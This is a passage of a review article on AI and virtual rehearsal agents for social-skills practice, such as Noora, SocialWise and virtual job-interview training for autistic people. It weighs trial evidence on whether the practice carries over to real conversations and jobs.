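# Conversational agents for practising social skills, and whether the practice carries over to people

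## What rehearsal with an agent is, and how transfer is measured

A rehearsal agent is a chatbot, virtual character or robot that a person uses to practise a social situation so they can handle it better with people. The situation may be small talk, a job interview, a refusal or an apology. Some agents only exchange typed messages. Others are on-screen characters that speak, nod and look at the user, and a few are physical robots. The main users are autistic people and people with social anxiety, though developers have built similar software for trainee counsellors, teachers and managers.

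The case for such agents starts with the high cost of training by a human professional and the scarcity of trainers, especially in rural areas (Tanaka, 2023, *The Validation of Automated Social Skills Training*). A program can repeat the same awkward conversation twenty times at any hour, and no classmate or colleague will remember the bad attempts. Whether this practice improves the user's next conversation with a person is a separate question. Clinicians call such carry-over generalisation. It is also called transfer, meaning improvement outside the practice setting, which here mainly means improvement with people.

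### Partner and coach

In a practice session, an agent can act as a simulated partner, playing an interviewer, classmate or angry customer, or as a coach, commenting on what the user did and suggesting alternatives. *Social Skill Training with Large Language Models* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction, calls the two roles AI Partner and AI Mentor, and argues that learners need both. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots, made simulated partners much easier to build because earlier simulations depended on scripts written by hand.

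A good practice partner has a consistent, plausible personality and may well hold mistaken or unfair opinions, as real people do, but a coach with those opinions would teach them to the learner. Ziems and colleagues want the coach's advice to draw on expert knowledge, fit the conversation that has just taken place and what the learner already knows, and come in a form the learner can use at that moment. A partner typically fails by drifting out of character in a long conversation or turning into a stereotype, while a coach typically fails by guessing why someone is struggling instead of asking. Such a coach might tell a frightened person to show more interest in others.

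An agent can act as a coach, a practice partner or both. CARE is only a coach. It offers volunteer counsellors in training suggested strategies and replies, which they can use, edit or ignore. GPTeach is mainly a partner. It simulates students who make mistakes and ask questions, so that new teaching assistants can practise on them. Rehearsal, a system for practising conflict, combines the two roles. The user argues with a simulated opponent, tries out other paths through the argument and gets feedback on strategy. People who had trained this way handled a later conflict, without help, better than control groups did.

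One character can also play both parts in turn. In Tanaka's system, an animated figure named Rei explains a skill, acts the other person in a role-play, and then reads out praise and corrections while the screen shows scores for eye contact, clarity and five other qualities. These scores are rough, correlating at best 0.53 with psychiatrists' ratings. Guevarra, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Guided Tutoring System for Social Skills Training*, separate the roles within the software by giving the language model a different prompt for feedback, but they had not yet run a study with users. If a system that combines both roles helps people, a trial of the whole system cannot show whether the benefit came from the conversation or the feedback.

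### A missing skill, or a fear of using it

Autism is a neurodevelopmental condition. A diagnosis requires both difficulties in social communication and restricted or repetitive behaviours or interests, all from early in development (Warner and Laugeson, 2025, *Socialization and Social Skills Programs for Autistic People Across the Lifespan*). A diagnosis does not imply a lack of interest in other people. Most autistic people express an interest in friendship and romance, yet they report fewer friends and relationships (Płatos, Wojaczek and Laugeson, 2023, *Fostering Friendship and Dating Skills Among Adults on the Autism Spectrum*). Social anxiety disorder is a different condition, a lasting and impairing fear of social situations in which one might be judged badly.

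Two people can stay out of the same conversation for different reasons. One doesn't know how to join in, what to listen for, or which pause is an opening, so instruction and practice suit them. The other knows all this but stays silent because the thought of being judged is unbearable. That person has more use for exposure, a treatment in which a person repeatedly enters feared situations, usually in rising order of difficulty. Mismatched help can do harm. A lesson on eye contact may give an anxious person one more thing to monitor, and repeated conversations without guidance may expose someone who lacks the skill to repeated rejection.

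Many people need both, because anxiety often accompanies autism, and years of conversations going wrong give people good reason to dread more of them. *Fit-for-purpose Psychological Interventions to Support the Well-Being of Autistic Adults*, a review of therapies, explains that some programmes include social skills training partly because people who know the dominant norms may feel less anxious about social situations. It also notes that UK guidance recommends such training for autistic adults, but that the training becomes contentious when it assumes there is one correct, non-autistic way to interact. The double empathy problem, the view that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, strengthens that objection.

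### Training led by people

Most rehearsal agents copy parts of an older procedure, social skills training with a human trainer. In the widely used version that the psychologist Alan Bellack and colleagues developed, the trainer breaks a skill into steps and demonstrates it (modelling), and the learner tries it in a role-play. The trainer then praises something specific, however poor the attempt, and asks for a change, so that the behaviour improves by small steps. The learner repeats the skill until it takes little thought. The four basic skills are expressing positive feelings, listening, making requests and declining requests, which is the hardest. Programmes for autistic young people usually run in weekly groups of two to six, with sessions of sixty to ninety minutes over twelve to sixteen weeks.

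Many programmes add homework, such as starting a conversation with a neighbour before the next session. All the other steps take place in a room with people who know the exercise, are patient with it and will not walk off. The method's known weakness is that gains made there often don't carry over to school, work or home.

### How a trial isolates the effect of training

People who score better after a course may have improved without it, because children mature and difficult periods pass. Researchers therefore compare them with people who did not take the course, preferably by assigning people to the two groups at random.

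Studies usually report the size of the difference as an effect size, d, which is the difference in change between the groups divided by the spread of scores. Suppose people typically differ from the average by 10 points on a questionnaire. If trained people gain 8 points and the others gain 3, the difference is 5 and d is 0.5. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. If scores are bell-shaped and the groups started level, a d of 0.5 means the average trained person scores higher than about 69 per cent of the comparison group. Many reviews report g, which is d corrected for small samples, but neither figure shows what the questionnaire measured.

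The easiest comparison group to set up is a waitlist control, whose members get the treatment later. It controls for changes that happen over time, but people on a waiting list don't get a weekly outing, an adult's attention or a reason to expect improvement, any of which might explain a gain in the treated group. An active control group does a different activity of similar length and with similar attention. *KONTAKT© for Australian adolescents on the autism spectrum*, the protocol of a trial with 90 participants aged 12 to 17, compares the KONTAKT social skills programme with a cooking course. Both ran for sixteen sessions of an hour and a half, in groups of six to eight.

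By follow-up, the KONTAKT group had progressed towards its members' personal social goals with a within-group effect size of 1.36, compared with 1.10 for the cooking group. The difference between the groups was 0.35, a real advantage for the training, but only a small part of the improvement researchers would have credited to it without the cooking group. In another KONTAKT trial, 84 children aged 8 to 12 took either the programme or an art course, and both groups progressed towards their goals with no reliable difference between them.

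Scores can also depend on who gives them. Parents who have taken a child to a clinic every week for months have reasons to see progress, which may bias their ratings. Blind raters avoid this problem because they don't know who had the training. In *Long-term social skills group training for children and adolescents*, a Swedish trial of a longer KONTAKT course, parents knew which group their child was in but teachers did not, and a survey confirmed that the teachers could guess no better than chance.

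### The record on transfer

The early evidence looked encouraging. *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about interventions for autism spectrum disorders?* reports a pooled analysis of five trials with 196 participants, in which social skills groups improved social competence by 0.47 and friendship quality by 0.41. But the risk of bias was high because of the nature of the treatment and the choice of outcome measures.

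Gates, Kang and Lerner (2017), in *Efficacy of group social skills interventions for youth with autism spectrum disorder*, pooled nineteen randomised trials and found a moderate average effect (g = 0.51). They then compared the effects by who had judged the outcomes.

| Source of the judgement | Effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Young people themselves, all answers | 0.92 |
| – what they know about social behaviour | 1.15 |
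| – what they actually do | 0.28, not reliably above zero |
| Performance on set tasks | 0.58 |
| Parents | 0.47 |
| Observers | 0.40 |
| Teachers | no reliable effect |

The young people had learned the rules and said so, but they did not reliably report acting on them, and their teachers, who see them with classmates all day, did not reliably notice a change. A later and larger analysis, *A Systematic Review of Implicit Versus Explicit Social Skills Group Programs* (Afsharnejad, Whitehorne-Smith and colleagues, 2024), pooled 49 trials and found signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies with disappointing results to go unpublished. Correcting for this bias left no overall effect, though young people, parents and researchers each still reported small gains. Such corrections rely on guesses about unseen studies, so the finding of no overall effect is uncertain, but the earlier average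 of 0.51 was probably too high.

Autistic children show the same drop from practised to unpractised behaviour in a neighbouring field. *From Self-Regulation to Function* (So, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 trials of programmes for managing emotions, behaviour and thoughts, a wider category than social skills training. The average effect on everyday functioning was 0.76 when the programme directly targeted the outcome measured and 0.25 when it did not. The comparison group mattered about as much. Effects on functioning averaged 0.74 against a waitlist or no treatment and 0.34 against an active control.

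The most instructive single trial is *A single-blind active-control randomized controlled trial of group-based social competence intervention* (Kang, Rosen and colleagues, 2025). It assigned 55 autistic young people, with an average age of twelve, to a drama-based group programme or an active control group with a closely matched structure. Both groups met weekly for ten sessions, and parents did not know which one their child attended. The researchers collected parents' questionnaires, observers' ratings of spontaneous play and talk, and the young people's ratings of one another. They also measured the timing of the N170, an electrical brain response to faces.

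Parents reported no more improvement in the drama group than in the other. But according to the children's peers, members of the drama group were liked more quickly and had more reciprocal friendships, in which each child named the other, both at the end and ten weeks later. The N170 timing also improved. The amount of improvement parents reported depended on which group they believed their child was in, which is a problem for the many studies that rely on parents who know the child's group. However, a trial that used only parent questionnaires would have missed the drama group's advantage with peers. The trial had 55 participants, so the friendship result needs repeating. If the friendships were between children who met every week in the same group, they would also be a smaller achievement than friendships made in the playground.

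A skill has to be learned before it can transfer, so a trial must test learning in the original setting too. Carruthers, Pickles and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Beyond intervention into daily life*, where they question clinicians' frequent claim that autistic people cannot carry a skill from one setting to another. Of 38 trials with autistic children under six, only twelve tested both learning and transfer, and nine of those could show that the children had learned the skill. In eight of the nine, at least some of it carried over to a different person, place or activity. These children were very young, and their parents, teachers or classmates delivered the training, which already brings it close to ordinary life. Still, some apparent failures to transfer a skill probably occur because the person never learned it.

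### The transfer ladder

For rehearsal agents, the most important change of setting is from agent to human. A five-level scale measures how far a test is from the practice. For example, a student who eats alone and wants to join some classmates at lunch might practise with three virtual characters at a virtual table. The student walks up, listens for the topic, waits for a pause, adds something relevant, and sits down if the others make room.

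Much of what developers measure does not reach the first level. Ziems and colleagues observe that language researchers mostly assess the system itself, for instance how believable its characters are or whether users would recommend it. Measuring users' confidence is not enough either, because the student may feel ready for the canteen and never go in. Questionnaires about fear are harder to dismiss, because for an anxious person less fear in ordinary weeks is much of the point, and only that person can report it. However, they don't measure what the person does.

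At Level 1, the student repeats the practised task with the same three characters and now waits for the pause. This shows that the student learned something, which makes any later failure easier to interpret. It doesn't show whether the student learned a social skill or just memorised the three characters and their lines.

At level 2, the student has a new conversation with an agent. The characters and topic are different, and perhaps nobody at the table looks up. Success here rules out simple memorising, but the student may have learned only how to talk to software, which rarely interrupts, changes the subject or acts offended.

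Level 3 is the first to involve another person, in a staged conversation. An actor and two research assistants sit at a table in a laboratory, the student tries to join them, and blind raters score the video. The test can show that the skill works on a person. But the student knows it is a test and is told when to begin, and the people at the table have agreed to be there. Carruthers and colleagues warn that structured tasks like this tend to underestimate the difficulties of daily life.

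Tanaka's trial of Rei reached this level and tested transfer to humans, but the result was weak. Nine healthy adults trained with the agent once a week for four weeks, and nine others did not. All of them then did role-plays with psychiatrists on subjects Rei had not covered, such as solving a problem with one's mother. Blind raters scored seven qualities, and the trained group improved more on only one, clarity. Participants had chosen their own group to fit their schedules, and with seven ratings and many questionnaire scores, one or two differences are likely to appear by chance.

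Level 4 is everyday behaviour, such as whether the student walks up to a table in the real canteen over the next few weeks without being prompted. Only this level shows whether people use the skills they have. It is harder to measure, because an observer sees one lunch hour, a diary depends on the person keeping it, and a teacher may not be in the canteen at all. Results can also differ between settings. In one trial that Carruthers and colleagues reviewed, with 152 young children, those who had the training started more exchanges with their parents at home, but teachers' ratings of communication at school showed no gain. The outcome depends on the classmates too, who may not make room even for a student who does everything right.

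The last level, 5, covers lasting outcomes such as friends or a job. For the student, this could mean that by spring they have people to eat with, one of whom calls at the weekend. Most users practise for the sake of these outcomes, but a trial has least control over them because they also depend on timetables, other pupils and luck. If no friendship forms, level 5 alone can't show whether the student never learned the skill, never used it, or used it with the wrong people. Few studies wait long enough to measure lasting outcomes. More than half of the social findings in trials with autistic adolescents rest on what participants reported straight after the programme, according to *The Methodological Quality and Intervention Fidelity of Randomised Controlled Trials*.

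A trial can test several levels at once, and the results may differ between levels or fade over time. *Investigating Social Competence in a Pilot Randomized Clinical Trial* describes a theatre-based programme for 47 autistic adults, which researchers assessed with brain recordings, memory tests, a staged conversation and questionnaires about daily life. Right after the course, participants did better than a waitlist group on the brain measure of memory for faces and on several questionnaires, including those on communication and social motivation. Two months later, only the gain in social motivation remained.

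## Noora, an AI coach for empathetic replies

Noora is a web app for practising one conversational skill, replying to someone who has just shared good or bad news. Lynn Kern Koegel, an autism specialist at Stanford University, and the computer scientist Monica Lam developed it with their teams for autistic adolescents and adults. In *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Koegel says the main goal is for the skill to carry over to real conversation. Many studies of such programs measure progress only inside the program, but the team tested Noora's users with a human partner.

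*Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, the 2025 report of that test by Koegel, Ponder and colleagues, traces the exercise to earlier in-person work. A clinician recorded weekly conversations with each autistic adult and played back the moments when the adult had missed a chance to show sympathy. The two then went over possible replies using a diagram. Everyone in that study improved, including in conversations outside the sessions, but each learner needed a trained clinician's time. Noora uses a language model in place of the clinician.

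### One exercise, step by step

An exercise starts with a leading statement such as "My current job is too stressful", which the app displays and reads aloud. The user clicks a button to rate the statement as positive, neutral or negative, and the app shows whether the rating is right. This step prepares the user to reply, since someone who has just rated a statement as negative is less likely to answer it with "Cool!".

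The user then types or speaks a reply. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, marks it as correct or incorrect and explains why. A user who says sorry and asks whether there is anyone to talk to about the job gets praise for showing concern, and confetti falls on the screen. A user who answers "Well mine isn't" gets a friendly opening phrase, an explanation that the reply sounds uncaring, and a better example. The next statement is on a different subject. A day's practice is ten exercises, which take about ten minutes according to the trial's registration, reproduced in trials.co's *Improving Social Communication in Individuals With ASD Using AI*.

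The team prepared about 330 statements in advance, some of them drafted by a language model, and several members checked each one and tagged its emotion. The team also wrote the example answers. Only the marking and comments are produced live, by GPT-4, because no list could cover every kind way to answer a remark. The researchers put instructions and a few worked examples of good feedback into GPT-4's prompt. To create the examples, they used a language model to simulate users with different personalities, picked out the replies that were hardest to judge, and wrote the feedback they wanted for each. Twenty autistic adolescents and adults tried an early version, and their comments led to the confetti and to statements with a clearer emotional tone.

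Two raters later checked 300 of the app's verdicts from the trial and agreed with 85 per cent. They rated 95 per cent of its comments as satisfactory and found none abusive. In the examples of disagreement that Koegel and colleagues give, the app was too strict. One participant answered a remark about stress with "Sorry to hear that. Me too." The app marked this wrong for shifting attention to the speaker, although both raters thought it was a perfectly good reply. The app also marked some sympathetic replies wrong because of their grammar.

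A user who trusted such a coach would conclude that "me too" is rude. *Noora*, a post on the blog Autism Answers Back, objects more broadly that such training teaches only one side of a conversation to empathise. Koegel and colleagues reply that the app accepts many kinds of answer, and that 51 of the 53 people they asked said they wanted to get better at socialising.

### Why Noora does not chat

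Noora's users can't choose a subject or keep a conversation going. The designers ruled this out partly because research suggests that autistic adults may trust chatbots very readily, which could leave them more isolated if they treated one as a friend. Koegel told the science journalist Eric Dolan that Noora "was not designed to be a 'friend' replacement" (Dolan, 2026, *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*). The designers also worried about hallucination, in which a language model produces fluent statements that are false or irrelevant. A model that only marks replies to pre-checked statements has fewer chances to do this. The team also used a commercial filter for abusive language, and when one adolescent swore at the app during the trial, it replied that such language was not acceptable.

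These limits make Noora unlikely to displace human company, since it offers nothing beyond ten minutes of drill. But they also remove most of the conversation. Noora is almost entirely a coach, and its role as a partner is limited to a single line. Many of its recommended replies end in a question, such as whether the speaker is looking for a new job, but the user never gets an answer. When a real colleague answers, the user has to listen, judge the colleague's mood again and find something else to say. Noora trains none of these skills.

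### The randomised trial

The trial ran from November 2023 to August 2024 with 30 participants aged 11 to 35, 26 of them male. All had a formal diagnosis of autism and could hold a conversation for twenty minutes, but in a first test each responded with empathy to no more than 60 per cent of the opportunities to do so. The researchers paired adolescents with adolescents and adults with adults, and a computerised coin flip decided who in each pair would start with Noora and who would wait. The Noora group was to do ten exercises a day, five days a week, for four weeks.

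The test was a video call of about twenty minutes, held before and after those four weeks. A specialist in special education chatted informally with the participant and worked in at least three pieces of bad news, such as waking up with a headache, and at least two pieces of good news, such as a weekend at the beach, as openings for empathy. The second call used similar openings but repeated none from the first. A participant's score was the percentage of openings that received a suitable reply. For bad news, "Bummer" or "That stinks" was enough, but "Uh huh", silence or a change of subject was not.

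| Group | Before | After | Reported average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noora (15 people) | 16.67% | 50.94% | 37.67 points |
| Waitlist (15 people) | 28.87% | 31.40% | 2.53 points |

The Noora group went from fewer than one suitable reply per call, out of five openings, to about two and a half, while the waitlist group stayed at about one and a half. An independent statistician compared the gains using a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks them and so does not assume they follow a bell curve. The result (U = 35) means that if every Noora user is compared with every person on the waitlist, the Noora user gained more in about 84 per cent of the pairs, counting ties as half. Chance would produce a difference this large less than one time in a hundred. Koegel and colleagues also report an effect size of 0.62, but this is on a scale that stops at 1 and cannot be compared with the d values of other trials.

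The Noora group's average scores before and after differ by 34.27 points, but the stated average gain is 37.67. This discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion. The gap between the groups at the start matters more. The Noora group began 12 points lower, and very low scores on a test with so few openings are partly bad luck, which tends to even out the second time. By the end the groups were 19.5 points apart, much less than the difference between their gains. The true benefit probably lies between those two figures.

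That uneven start may be related to a technical fault that showed the first ten people assigned to Noora some statements that did not call for empathy. The researchers removed all ten from the study, recruited ten others, and matched them with people in the control group in the order they finished their tests. Two thirds of the Noora group joined after the original draw, so random assignment no longer ensures that the two groups were alike.

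The blinding was better than in most trials of social skills training. In 28 of the 30 final calls, the conversation partner did not know whether the participant had used Noora. A second specialist, also unaware of who had used it, rescored twenty recordings and agreed with 88 per cent of the original scores. The main result did not rely on ratings from parents, whose hopes for improvement can bias their judgement. Koegel is a partner in an autism consultancy and edits the journal that published the trial, but according to the paper she took no part in the editorial process.

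Nobody dropped out, and twelve of the fifteen users did more than the planned 200 exercises. Those twelve completed between 259 and 389 over 19 to 38 days, and the other three completed 153, 146 and 55. The average was about 266, which at a minute per exercise comes to less than four and a half hours, compared with 24 hours for the KONTAKT course for adolescents.

The benefit was uneven. At least two users went from 20 per cent to 100 per cent, while about a third of the group made only small gains. The researchers offered another four weeks of practice to a few of the people who had gained little or nothing. All of them improved, but this extra practice had no comparison group.

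### Knowing the reply and giving it

Scores inside the app rose much less than scores with people. Koegel and colleagues compared each user's first 50 exercises with the last 50, leaving out one person who had done only 55. Ten of the remaining fourteen improved, by an average of 13 points. One stayed the same and three declined, two of them by a single reply. Users rated the emotion of the statements correctly 93 per cent of the time, so they seldom had trouble recognising good or bad news in a plain sentence.

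One of the users who went from 20 to 100 per cent in the human conversation had already scored 88 per cent in the first 50 exercises. At the start, this person could nearly always give a kind reply when prompted by the app, but rarely did so when someone mentioned a problem in passing. So the main effect of the four weeks of practice can't have been to teach this person how to put a sympathetic sentence together.

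Perhaps the repetition made the reply come quickly enough to be useful. People in a conversation have a second or two to notice the opening, choose some words and say them, which is why social skills trainers have learners repeat a skill. Before the training, another participant responded to news of a twisted ankle with "Um, um, um, I don't know what to say." Afterwards, when told about a friend's broken shoulder, the same person said sorry and asked whether the friend needed surgery.

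Noora's users may also have scored higher because they could guess what the test measured. Someone who has answered 250 remarks about headaches, sprains and stressful jobs, and then hears about a headache on a call with the same research team, can guess what the researchers are listening for. People on the waitlist had no such hint. Blind scoring doesn't remove this advantage, because it only keeps information from the scorers. A control group that spent the four weeks reading about empathy, or knew what the test measured, would show how much of the gain came from the hint. The trial also had no group that answered the statements without feedback, so it cannot separate the effect of coaching from that of practice alone, which is the central comparison in the Lend an Ear experiment.

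The call with a person puts Noora at level 3 of the transfer ladder, a staged conversation, which is further than most rehearsal software gets. But the call closely resembles the exercise. In both, someone makes a remark with an obvious emotion in it, and one suitable sentence is enough for full marks. Training programmes generally look stronger on outcomes they directly target, as So and colleagues found for everyday functioning, and here the target and the test are almost the same. The score does not measure whether the partner felt better understood.

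The only evidence from everyday life is the users' own reports. Eleven of the fifteen agreed that they could use the skills regularly in conversation. The number who felt confident or very confident about responding to other people's good or bad fortune rose from seven to nine in the Noora group and fell from six to four on the waitlist. The number who felt this confident about asking questions to keep a conversation going rose more, from three to nine in the Noora group and from three to six on the waitlist. Koegel and colleagues did not measure friendships or employment. They also do not report whether the gains lasted, although the trial's registration from before recruitment began, reproduced on trials.co, included a follow-up after one month.

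### Three interns at a hospital

Dolan describes a second study, in which three autistic interns at a hospital, aged 19 to 22, used Noora before or after their shifts three days a week. Their job coaches started brief conversations with them, in person or by phone, and mentioned, for example, making a mistake at work or feeling overwhelmed. The coaches then recorded how the interns responded.

Three people are too few to split into groups, so the researchers used a multiple-baseline design. They tested every intern repeatedly before any training, then introduced the app to each at a different time. One intern might start in week three, another in week five and the last in week seven. If a friendlier supervisor or growing familiarity with the hospital caused the improvement, all three would tend to improve at about the same time. If each intern's replies improve only after that intern starts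 training, while the others' replies stay the same until they start, the training is the more likely cause. Coincidence becomes less likely with each additional intern who follows this pattern.

The first intern responded with empathy about half the time before training and between 75 and 100 per cent of the time afterwards. The second rose from an average of about 29 per cent to consistently high scores. The third, who had mostly given brief, literal answers, eventually reached 90 per cent, but his marked improvement came once he was allowed to dictate his replies to the app, which makes it harder to tell how much of it was due to the training. In the randomised trial, nine people typed nearly everything, five spoke and one did both. The researchers found no link between the method and the results, but typing seems to have been an obstacle for this intern.

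These conversations come closer to everyday behaviour than the video calls did, because they took place during ordinary working days and nobody told the intern that a test was about to start. But the openings were still planned, and they came from job coaches, whose work is to support the intern. A tired nurse who mentions a bad shift and gets no answer may not bother next time. The coaches also recorded the replies themselves, and since they worked alongside the interns, they may well have noticed who had begun using the app. The staggered start does not prevent that knowledge from influencing their scores.

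### The registered trial

The published empathy trial is part of a larger registration, NCT05987774, with 540 planned participants. The registration covers several Noora modules, including asking relevant questions, talking the right amount, giving compliments, responding tactfully and staying on topic. Each module is to have 30 adolescents and 30 adults, half of them on a waiting list. The empathy trial instead combined the two age groups in a single sample of 30.

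The trial-tracking site Syfrah (2023) lists the study as recruiting, in an entry that includes changes up to May 2024. The entry gives June 2027 as the expected completion date for the main results and 2050 as the end of the whole study. In August 2025, Stanford HAI reported that the team was testing other modules and still looking for participants. Both studies with results concern empathetic replies.

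More participants will not settle the main doubts, because every module uses the same design. Each module is compared with a waiting list and tested in a conversation with planned opportunities to use the skill. The only other listed outcome is a survey of comfort in social situations and satisfaction with the app. If all 540 people take part, the researchers will know with more confidence whether each module works better than no training. They also plan to ask at the start whether participants have a job and how many social events they attend each week. Asking again a year later would give some idea of whether the practice affects work and social life, but the record does not list either answer as an outcome.

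### SocialWise and open role-play

SocialWise (Tang, 2025), a browser app for autistic people, lets users practise the back-and-forth that Noora leaves out. The user picks a situation, such as ordering food or joining a group, or describes their own. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, plays the other person by voice or text and keeps track of what both have said, so when the user asks a question, they get an answer and have to respond to it.

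In SocialWise, the coach appears only when the user presses a button. The software then searches a collection of documents on autism therapy, adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt, and displays a page of strengths, points to improve and alternative wordings. The user can return to the same conversation and try one of these wordings. Noora corrects mistakes immediately, whereas a SocialWise user could repeat the same mistake for half an hour without asking for feedback. Open role-play also lacks some of Noora's safeguards. The documents guide the feedback, but no one has checked the partner's lines in advance, and users can enter any situation, including a chat with a friend.

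SocialWise has far less evidence behind it than Noora. Tang asked 34 autistic adults aged 18 to 34 for their opinion of it after at least one role-play. They rated its helpfulness at 4.15 out of 5, and all of them said they would recommend it. The study had no comparison group and did not test how participants spoke to the app or to other people, so its results do not reach even the first level of the ladder. Half of the participants named less anxiety during real conversations as a benefit, but some may have completed only one role-play before answering, so their answers are better read as hopes about the app than as evidence of its effect.

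## Virtual Interview Training and whether it leads to jobs

Virtual Reality Job Interview Training, or VR-JIT, is an online program in which users practise job interviews with a virtual hiring manager. The training company SIMmersion developed it in 2012 with Matthew Smith, a social work researcher now at the University of Michigan, to help adults with serious mental illness (Medical Xpress, *Virtual training gives young adults with autism stronger interview skills*, 2021). A later version, Virtual Interview Training for Transition Age Youth (VIT-TAY), is for autistic people moving from school to work.

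Smith's team followed users for six to nine months and counted how many found work, which Noora's developers did not do. Employment is a lasting outcome, level 5 on the transfer ladder.

### An interview with Molly Porter

Despite its name, VR-JIT runs on an ordinary computer. *Improving Employment and Reducing Recidivism among Prison Offenders* (Smith, 2025) describes a session. The user reads short lessons on interview skills, such as sounding honest and showing interest in the position, and then fills in an online application for one of eight jobs at a fictional company called Wondersmart. The application affects what happens in the interview; for example, if the user reports a criminal conviction, the hiring manager may ask about it.

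An actor plays the manager, Molly Porter, in recorded video. After each question, the user chooses a reply from an on-screen list of good and bad answers and reads it aloud to speech recognition software. SIMmersion's program picks Molly's next line by probability, taking into account the difficulty level, the conversation so far and how well she and the user are getting on. This keeps users from memorising a path to the end, as they could if each reply led to one fixed next line. An inappropriate answer can change her manner and her later questions.

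Molly is friendly at the easy level, direct at the medium level and stern at the hard level. In a trial in two prisons, trainees moved up a level after scoring at least 90 out of 100 in one of their first few interviews, or after five attempts whatever their score.

The coach is a separate character, SIMantha, who gives a thumbs up or thumbs down after each reply. The user can press a help button to see why. Afterwards the user can replay the conversation, including their own voice, and read a transcript with helpful replies in green, harmful ones in red and neutral ones in black. For example, a user who calls an assault conviction "just a misunderstanding" reads that Molly will worry it could happen again, because the applicant doesn't seem sorry. The session ends with comments on each skill and a score out of 100, and users who score 90 or more get the job.

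A separate character gives the advice, so Molly never has to step out of her role. But Virtual Interview Training, unlike Noora and SocialWise, doesn't require users to compose sentences. Instructors in the prison trial suggested letting trainees give their own answers. They also reported that in large classes fewer trainees used the microphone, and the rest clicked their replies without speaking.

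### The version for autistic young people

*Using community-engaged methods to adapt virtual reality job-interview training* describes how Smith, Pinto and colleagues revised VR-JIT with members of the autism community, who reviewed it and suggested changes. The new version requires a fourth-grade reading level (about age nine or ten) instead of sixth-grade, and shows six to eight possible replies at a time instead of ten to fifteen. It has fourteen jobs to interview for and two interviewers, a Latina woman and an African American man.

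VIT-TAY also introduces the skills gradually. Easy interviews cover four, medium ones seven and hard ones all ten. A video coach named Kendra explains each skill and goes over the results, and users can spend earned tokens on extra advice from her. The interview works as before, with the same kinds of feedback.

### The school trial

The main test of VIT-TAY took place in five high schools, with 71 autistic students aged 16 to 26. In *Virtual interview training for autistic transition age youth*, Smith, Sherwood and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 48 students to use the program alongside their school's usual employment preparation, and 23 to the usual preparation alone. The students' own teachers ran the training. A conference abstract of the trial, *Virtual Interview Training for Autistic Transition-Age Youth* (2021), reports that trainees completed an average of 15 virtual interviews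 and spent just under three and a half hours talking with the virtual managers.

Every student also did a mock interview before and after the training period. The VIT-TAY group improved more on a total score for eleven skills and on the raters' overall impression. The researchers class these effects as medium to large. The group's anxiety about interviews also fell further, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6 times in 100, slightly more often than the conventional limit of 5. The two groups did not differ in how their confidence in interviewing changed.

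Whether the training led to jobs depends on which jobs are counted. Six months later, 20 of the 48 students in the VIT-TAY group (42 per cent) and 7 of the 23 comparison students (30 per cent) had found work of some kind. Shenk, Krantz and Shattuck (2022), in *Evidence on the Effectiveness of Programs, Models, and Strategies*, a review for the US Department of Labor, report that this difference was not statistically significant. They also report that twelve trainees and none of the comparison students were in competitive integrated employment, which means a job in an ordinary workplace, at minimum wage or above, that the employer has not set aside for a disabled person. If those twelve jobs had been distributed at random among the 71 students, the chance of all twelve going to trainees would have been about 1 in 180.

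Subtracting one count from the other leaves eight trainees (17 per cent) and seven comparison students (30 per cent) with some other kind of job. According to Medical Xpress, nearly 17 per cent of trainees turned an internship or volunteer post into a job at the same place. That is also eight people, possibly the same eight. An employer who has watched someone work for months has less need for an interview, so interview training may have made little difference for these trainees.

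The stricter definition comes from US employment law and suits the question better, since jobs on the open market are the ones that usually require an interview. But none of the 23 comparison students had a job that met it, and if two of their seven jobs had, the difference would no longer have been reliable. The comparison group also had no extra activity to match the hours trainees spent on teacher-supervised interviews, so the trial can't separate the effect of the simulator from that of the additional time.

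### Smaller trials and a larger one

VR-JIT's first trial with autistic people had 26 participants aged 18 to 31. *The use of virtual reality and augmented reality in psychosocial rehabilitation*, a review, reports that those who used it improved more than the control group in live role-played interviews and in confidence. Of the 23 who answered a survey six months later, eight of the 15 trained adults and two of the eight in the control group had accepted a competitive job or volunteer position. The review describes all of these as jobs, although volunteer positions were counted. The groups were so small that one more success in the control group would have raised its rate from 25 to 38 per cent.

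The Kessler Foundation (2022), a research organisation in New Jersey, describes a pilot trial of the adult version with autistic adolescents. Its researchers saw the trial as evidence that the program could fit into a school curriculum. Genova, Lancaster and colleagues (2021), in *A pilot RCT of virtual reality job interview training in transition-age youth*, call the results preliminary evidence of feasibility and effectiveness. The pilot shows that a team elsewhere could run the training, although Smith was a co-author. It did not track whether participants later found work. A review update, *Interventions for improving employment outcomes for persons with autism spectrum disorders*, found no study outside Smith's work that specifically tested VR-JIT's effect on autistic people's employment.

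Smith's team also has a financial interest in the results. SIMmersion sells both programs. Shenk and colleagues note that the University of Michigan receives royalties on sales, and that three SIMmersion employees who owned stock in the company co-authored one of the trials. An independent trial would be more valuable for this reason, though these interests don't invalidate the existing ones.

NCT06291233, a trial that plans to enrol 200 autistic people, should give a more precise estimate. According to MedPath's *Interview TIME*, it compares the training with usual services, and staff are assessing participants' employment history, mood and autistic traits. It is registered as having an active control group, although usual services may not involve the same amount of time or attention as the training. Syfrah lists a March 2024 start date and 15 active sites, with enrolment by invitation still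 under way. The team has not yet published results.

### Supported employment

Outside autism, VR-JIT has been tested as an addition to individual placement and support (IPS), a service that helps people with serious mental illness find ordinary jobs quickly and supports them once they are in work. This is a harder test because about 55 per cent of IPS clients usually find a job, so VR-JIT has to improve on help that already works. *An RCT of Virtual Reality Job Interview Training* reports on a trial with 90 clients of a Chicago agency, whose average age was 46. The researchers assigned 54 to IPS with VR-JIT and 36 to IPS alone. Nearly half of the IPS-only group did at least one practice interview with their employment specialist.

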